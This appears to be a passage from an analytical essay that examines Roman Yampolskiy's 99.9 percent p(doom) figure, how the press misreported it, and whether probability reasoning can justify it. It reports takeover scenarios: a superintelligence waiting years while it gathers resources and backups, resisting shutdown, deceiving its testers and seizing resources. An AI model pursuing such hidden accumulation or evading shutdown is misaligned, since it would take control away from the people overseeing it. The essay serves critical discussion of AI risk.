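Most errors are minor. Yampolskiy's own examples of AI failures include a spell checker getting a word wrong, which could not cause extinction however often it happened. His conclusion follows only if some ordinary errors are fatal and beyond repair. Even if only slightly more than two in every million billion errors were fatal, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.9 percent, assuming the errors were independent. But the share could also be zero, if a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together while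 people fail to respond. We can't work out which is the case from the number of decisions.

Yampolskiy also described how losing control could lead to catastrophe. He told Fridman that a superintelligence might wait a decade, gathering resources and making backups, before it acted against people. He compared what it would do then to past encounters between civilizations, saying the result was genocide "every single time" a technologically advanced civilization visited a more primitive one. When Fridman replied that Genghis Khan at least let people join him, Yampolskiy asked what humans would have to contribute to a superintelligence.

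He was more cautious in the 2020 paper. "Loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk," he wrote, only that people are no longer in charge. He also thought developers might trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial while posing only a limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that partial safety is worthless, unless the weaker system falls short of superintelligence, in which case it is close to what he recommends now.

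## How the figure was reported and whether it can be justified

Most people who have heard of Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent figure probably saw it in a headline, without the argument behind it. Reporters have repeated the number for more than two years, and some have reported the opposite of his conclusion.

### How the number spread

Business Insider wrote in June 2024 that Yampolskiy had told Fridman he "pegs it as 99.9% within the next hundred years", although only Fridman had stated a figure. The rest of the article is fairly faithful to the interview. Its weakest sentence reports Yampolskiy as saying that people need a perpetual safety machine to control AI, which is close to his words but leaves out his point that nobody can build one.

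Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* turned the omission into an error by stating that Yampolskiy "recommends the development of a perpetual safety machine". Its summary suggests that such a machine might stop AI from ending humanity. The article uses the same remarks about jailbreaks and bug-free software that Business Insider had picked out of a two-hour conversation, so the mistake probably began with Business Insider's sentence. It also describes p(doom) as "an equation", which could make readers think somebody had calculated the number.

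Asiae's *99.9% Chance of Human Extinction Within 100 Years*, from a South Korean business newspaper, credits Business Insider and misreports a different line. Yampolskiy had said that people had managed to make every large language model do something its developers did not intend. Asiae reports him as saying that probably no model has ever done so. The article concludes that the way to reduce the danger is to develop reliable safety measures. Yampolskiy wants engineers to stop building general systems, but readers of either article would think he was asking them to work harder on safety.

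Interviewers then repeated the figure to him. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, Geoff Nielson presented 99.99 percent as a recent prediction that had "made the rounds", and Yampolskiy did not dispute it. Nielson also said in his introduction that Yampolskiy believes "there's nothing we can do to stop it". But a few minutes later, Yampolskiy said he hoped that the people who run and fund the labs would see that they could not win and would agree to slow down out of self-interest.

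By 2026 the figure was being reported without its original date. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026), published on 2 October, attributes it to "a recent podcast appearance". The article's 99.9 percent figure, time frame of a century and argument that no AI system so far has been completely reliable all match Business Insider's summary of the Fridman interview 28 months earlier. IBTimes UK may have meant a newer podcast, but when Nate Hagens interviewed Yampolskiy that September, Hagens said only "north of ninety-nine percent".

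The figure came up again after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in early September with a post on X accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. News outlets had to explain p(doom) to readers who didn't know the term, and Scribner listed Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent first among a few examples.

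### Reactions and other people's estimates

Few researchers seem to have responded directly to the Fridman interview. Some of the responses to the number itself come from ordinary readers, including those in *AI extinction during our lifetime*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum that opens with Business Insider's figure. One reader asked what proof Yampolskiy had. Another wrote that it is "generally unwise to rely on extreme values", meaning values near zero or 100. This objection is stronger than the reader made it seem.

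Others on the thread pointed out that people can cut off the power. Yampolskiy hears this after every interview, and he joked to Nielson that he would like to write a paper with the commenters who had solved the problem. He answers that a superintelligence would run on many machines, keep backups and outthink anyone trying to shut it down. One forum user conceded part of this by adding "as it stands today".

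Business Insider compared his figure with a survey of 2,700 AI researchers that, it reported, gave "only a 5% chance" of human extinction. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023. The 5 percent is a median, so about half the respondents gave that much or more. The mean was 14.4 percent, because a minority gave far higher numbers. The question covered a similarly severe and permanent loss of power as well as extinction, and it asked about the next 100 years, which makes the survey's estimate one of the few with the same time frame as Fridman's question.

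| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Time frame | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Business Insider |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | A decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Scribner |
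| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | None given | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | None given | Scribner |

Forecasters have tried to be more precise. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) describes a 2022 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. Specialists in existential risk gave the highest median probability of extinction by AI before 2100, 4.75 percent. In nearly every group the individual answers ran from zero to about 75 percent, so Yampolskiy's figure would have been above that range. Harford reports on a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.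 Both periods are much shorter than a century, and a low risk by 2050 doesn't rule out a high one by 2124.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, distrusts such estimates, including his own. He told CNN that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. In June 2024 he said his own impression was that the risk was above 50 percent, but his estimate was 10 to 20 percent after he took other people's views into account. Yampolskiy does not visibly adjust his figure in this way, although most of the people he disagrees with know the field.

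Shendruk goes further than Hinton and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and airlines have a century of crash records, but nobody has a record of extinctions by AI. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special evidence or models to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. She thinks averaging the hunches doesn't help. She also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", accidentally showing how easily these numbers change in the retelling.

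Her criticism works well against an estimate of 10 or 20 percent given without an argument. It is less decisive against Yampolskiy, who doesn't claim to have derived his figure from past cases. People can be confident about events with no track record if they have a good enough argument. For example, they can reject a perpetual motion machine without statistics on how often earlier ones failed. His number therefore has to be judged by his argument, which means asking how many things have to happen for catastrophe to follow and how sure anyone can be that the reasoning is right.

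### From a conditional probability to an overall one

Paul Christiano wrote in September 2026, after he joined OpenAI's board, that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it". Axios quotes him as adding that most people "could die" in that case, which is a weaker claim than his expectation about losing control. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put his own probability at 50 percent in October, also on the condition that somebody creates superintelligence.

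To get from a conditional probability to the chance of catastrophe overall, the condition has to go into the sum. On Yampolskiy's main route to disaster, people build superintelligence, they lose control of it, and it destroys humanity. Suppose each of these is 99 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97,

or 97 percent. This multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps as given.

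For the overall probability to reach 99.9 percent, each step would need a probability of about 99.97 percent, or a one in 3,000 chance of failing. It is hard to justify such near-certainty that governments won't agree to a ban or that no disaster will halt chip production, both of which Yampolskiy has mentioned as possible. The last step is even harder to justify if "doom" means extinction. Someone who thinks one in ten uncontrolled superintelligences would keep people alive, perhaps as pets, can't put the probability of extinction by this route above 90 percent, however sure they are of the other steps.

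There are two fair objections to this sum. The first is that splitting any prediction into enough steps will make it look unlikely, because a cautious person lowers the probability a little at each one. With three steps that effect is small, and Yampolskiy described his estimate to Nielson as following a "chain" of assumptions. The second objection is that catastrophe could happen without superintelligence. He told Nielson that people might use AI as a tool to make a new virus or attack nuclear plants. But to raise the total from 97 to 99.9 percent, these routes would have to lead to catastrophe in about 97 percent of the remaining cases. Yampolskiy doesn't suggest anything like that, and he said such a virus might kill many people but perhaps not everyone.

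### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far the sum takes the reasoning for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what happens when it isn't. They were writing about the opposite kind of claim, the assurances by physicists that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN had almost no chance of destroying the world. An expert who reports a risk of one in a billion, they argued, has really given the risk on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

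P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt pulls extremely high estimates down. Suppose Yampolskiy's argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99.9 percent likely. Suppose also that it has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and that the risk would be 20 percent in that case. Then

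P(X) = 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.959.

The calculation gives about 96 percent. The 5 and 20 percent figures are illustrative, and a reader who found the gaps in his argument serious would put the chance of error far above 5 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the result falls to about 60 percent.

The formula can also be used to find how small the chance of error in the argument must be to justify a given figure. Even if a sound argument made catastrophe certain, and the risk were 20 percent if the argument was wrong, an overall figure of 99.9 percent would require the chance of error to be only one in 800. The 99.999999 percent reported in March 2024 would require it to be one in 80 million. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90 percent likely even if Yampolskiy is mistaken could reach 99.9 percent with a one in 100 chance of error, but would need some other reason for the 90 percent.

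One in 800 is a demanding standard for any argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a study of retractions in medical journals, that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Yampolskiy would need about as much confidence in an argument covering the next hundred years of politics and engineering as this minimum rate would allow in an ordinary medical paper.

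Yampolskiy's doubts about verification make an overall p(doom) of 99.9 percent hard to defend. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he treated 99.9 percent assurance as too little for an AI system. To hold a p(doom) that high, he must be about that sure of his own reasoning, most of which nobody can check line by line.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately for mistakes. The theory here includes results like Rice's theorem, which there is little reason to doubt, and the calculations are simple. Most of the doubt is about the model, which has to connect the lack of a perfect guarantee to the loss of control and then to disaster. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the features that matter at the precision required, and a prediction of 99.9 percent requires a great deal of precision.

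Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion doesn't avoid the problem. If his argument is sound, the chance of controlling a superintelligence forever is zero. Ord and colleagues discuss this case and point out that a claim of impossibility is also only as certain as the beliefs behind it. Physicists have tested the laws of thermodynamics in many ways, but the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence has had no comparable test because nobody has built one.

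### "Keep adding nines"

When Nielson asked whether 99.99 percent was missing a couple of nines, Yampolskiy answered, "Keep adding nines." He explained that he kept meeting people who had their own p(doom), for reasons independent of his, and that each time "another nine has to be added logically". He may have been half joking, but the remark has a real calculation behind it.

If there were several independent causes of doom, each with a 90 percent chance of being enough by itself, humanity would survive only if all of them failed. The chance of survival would be 10 percent with one cause, 1 percent with two, and 0.1 percent with three, which gives a p(doom) of 99.9 percent. Each further cause adds another nine to that figure. If each cause had only a 50 percent chance, it would take ten to reach 99.9 percent.

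The causes he has in mind are very unlikely to be independent in this way. A superintelligence might deceive its testers, seize resources, or rewrite its own goals, but all three require somebody to build one first. If there is a 1 percent chance that nobody does, these causes can't bring the total above 99 percent, however many there are. They also tend to depend on people failing to notice and recover, so a good method of recovery would guard against many of them at once.

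He could mean independent arguments instead of independent causes. Ord and colleagues say that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. Two arguments might each support 99.9 percent and each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 0.25 percent of the time, and the estimate rises from 96 percent to 99.7 percent. But people who worry about AI often read the same books and talk to each other, so they may well share a mistake. And a stranger's p(doom) of 15 percent is some evidence of danger, but not enough to cut the chance of survival by a factor of ten.

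The rule also only raises the estimate. Nielson asked Yampolskiy whether he had heard any really good arguments against worrying, and he said there were none. He described optimism as an admission of bias. If every new reason for doom adds a nine and no reason for hope takes one away, the number will rise regardless of the actual risk.

Just over a minute after telling Nielson to add nines, Yampolskiy acknowledged that there might be "a mistake in my argumentation" that other people would discover. Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for this same doubt, and Yampolskiy deserves credit for raising it. But a figure of 99.99 percent leaves only one chance in 10,000 for every way of surviving, including the chance that his argument is mistaken and the chance that people decide not to build superintelligence.

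### Whether the exact figure matters

Yampolskiy could accept all of this without weakening his case much, because a p(doom) of 96 percent, or 60, is still a reason to stop. He told Fridman that a 10 percent risk would be enough, and many others agree. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Fortune (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that even a 1 percent chance of an event as bad as extinction is "not acceptable".

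The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety even though he didn't know how worried he should be.

The strength of this argument depends on how much would be lost by stopping. Yampolskiy thinks the loss would be small, because narrow systems could deliver most of the scientific and financial benefits. He told Nielson that people who already have hundreds of billions have no reason to gamble everything for another 1 percent. If he is right about narrow AI, even a small risk from superintelligence isn't worth taking. But if he is wrong, a ban might also mean giving up cures or defenses against other disasters. Harford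 objects to p(doom) partly because it draws attention away from such disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics.

The size of the number matters more for choosing between a ban and safety research. Gowers' figure of eight million lives depends on research being able to lower the risk. Bengio responded to the danger by founding LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build AI that does not act as an agent and could help keep other systems safe. Both projects make sense at a p(doom) of 10 or 60 percent if further work could lower it. If control is impossible, that work can at best delay the danger, and the only decision left is whether to build superintelligence at all.
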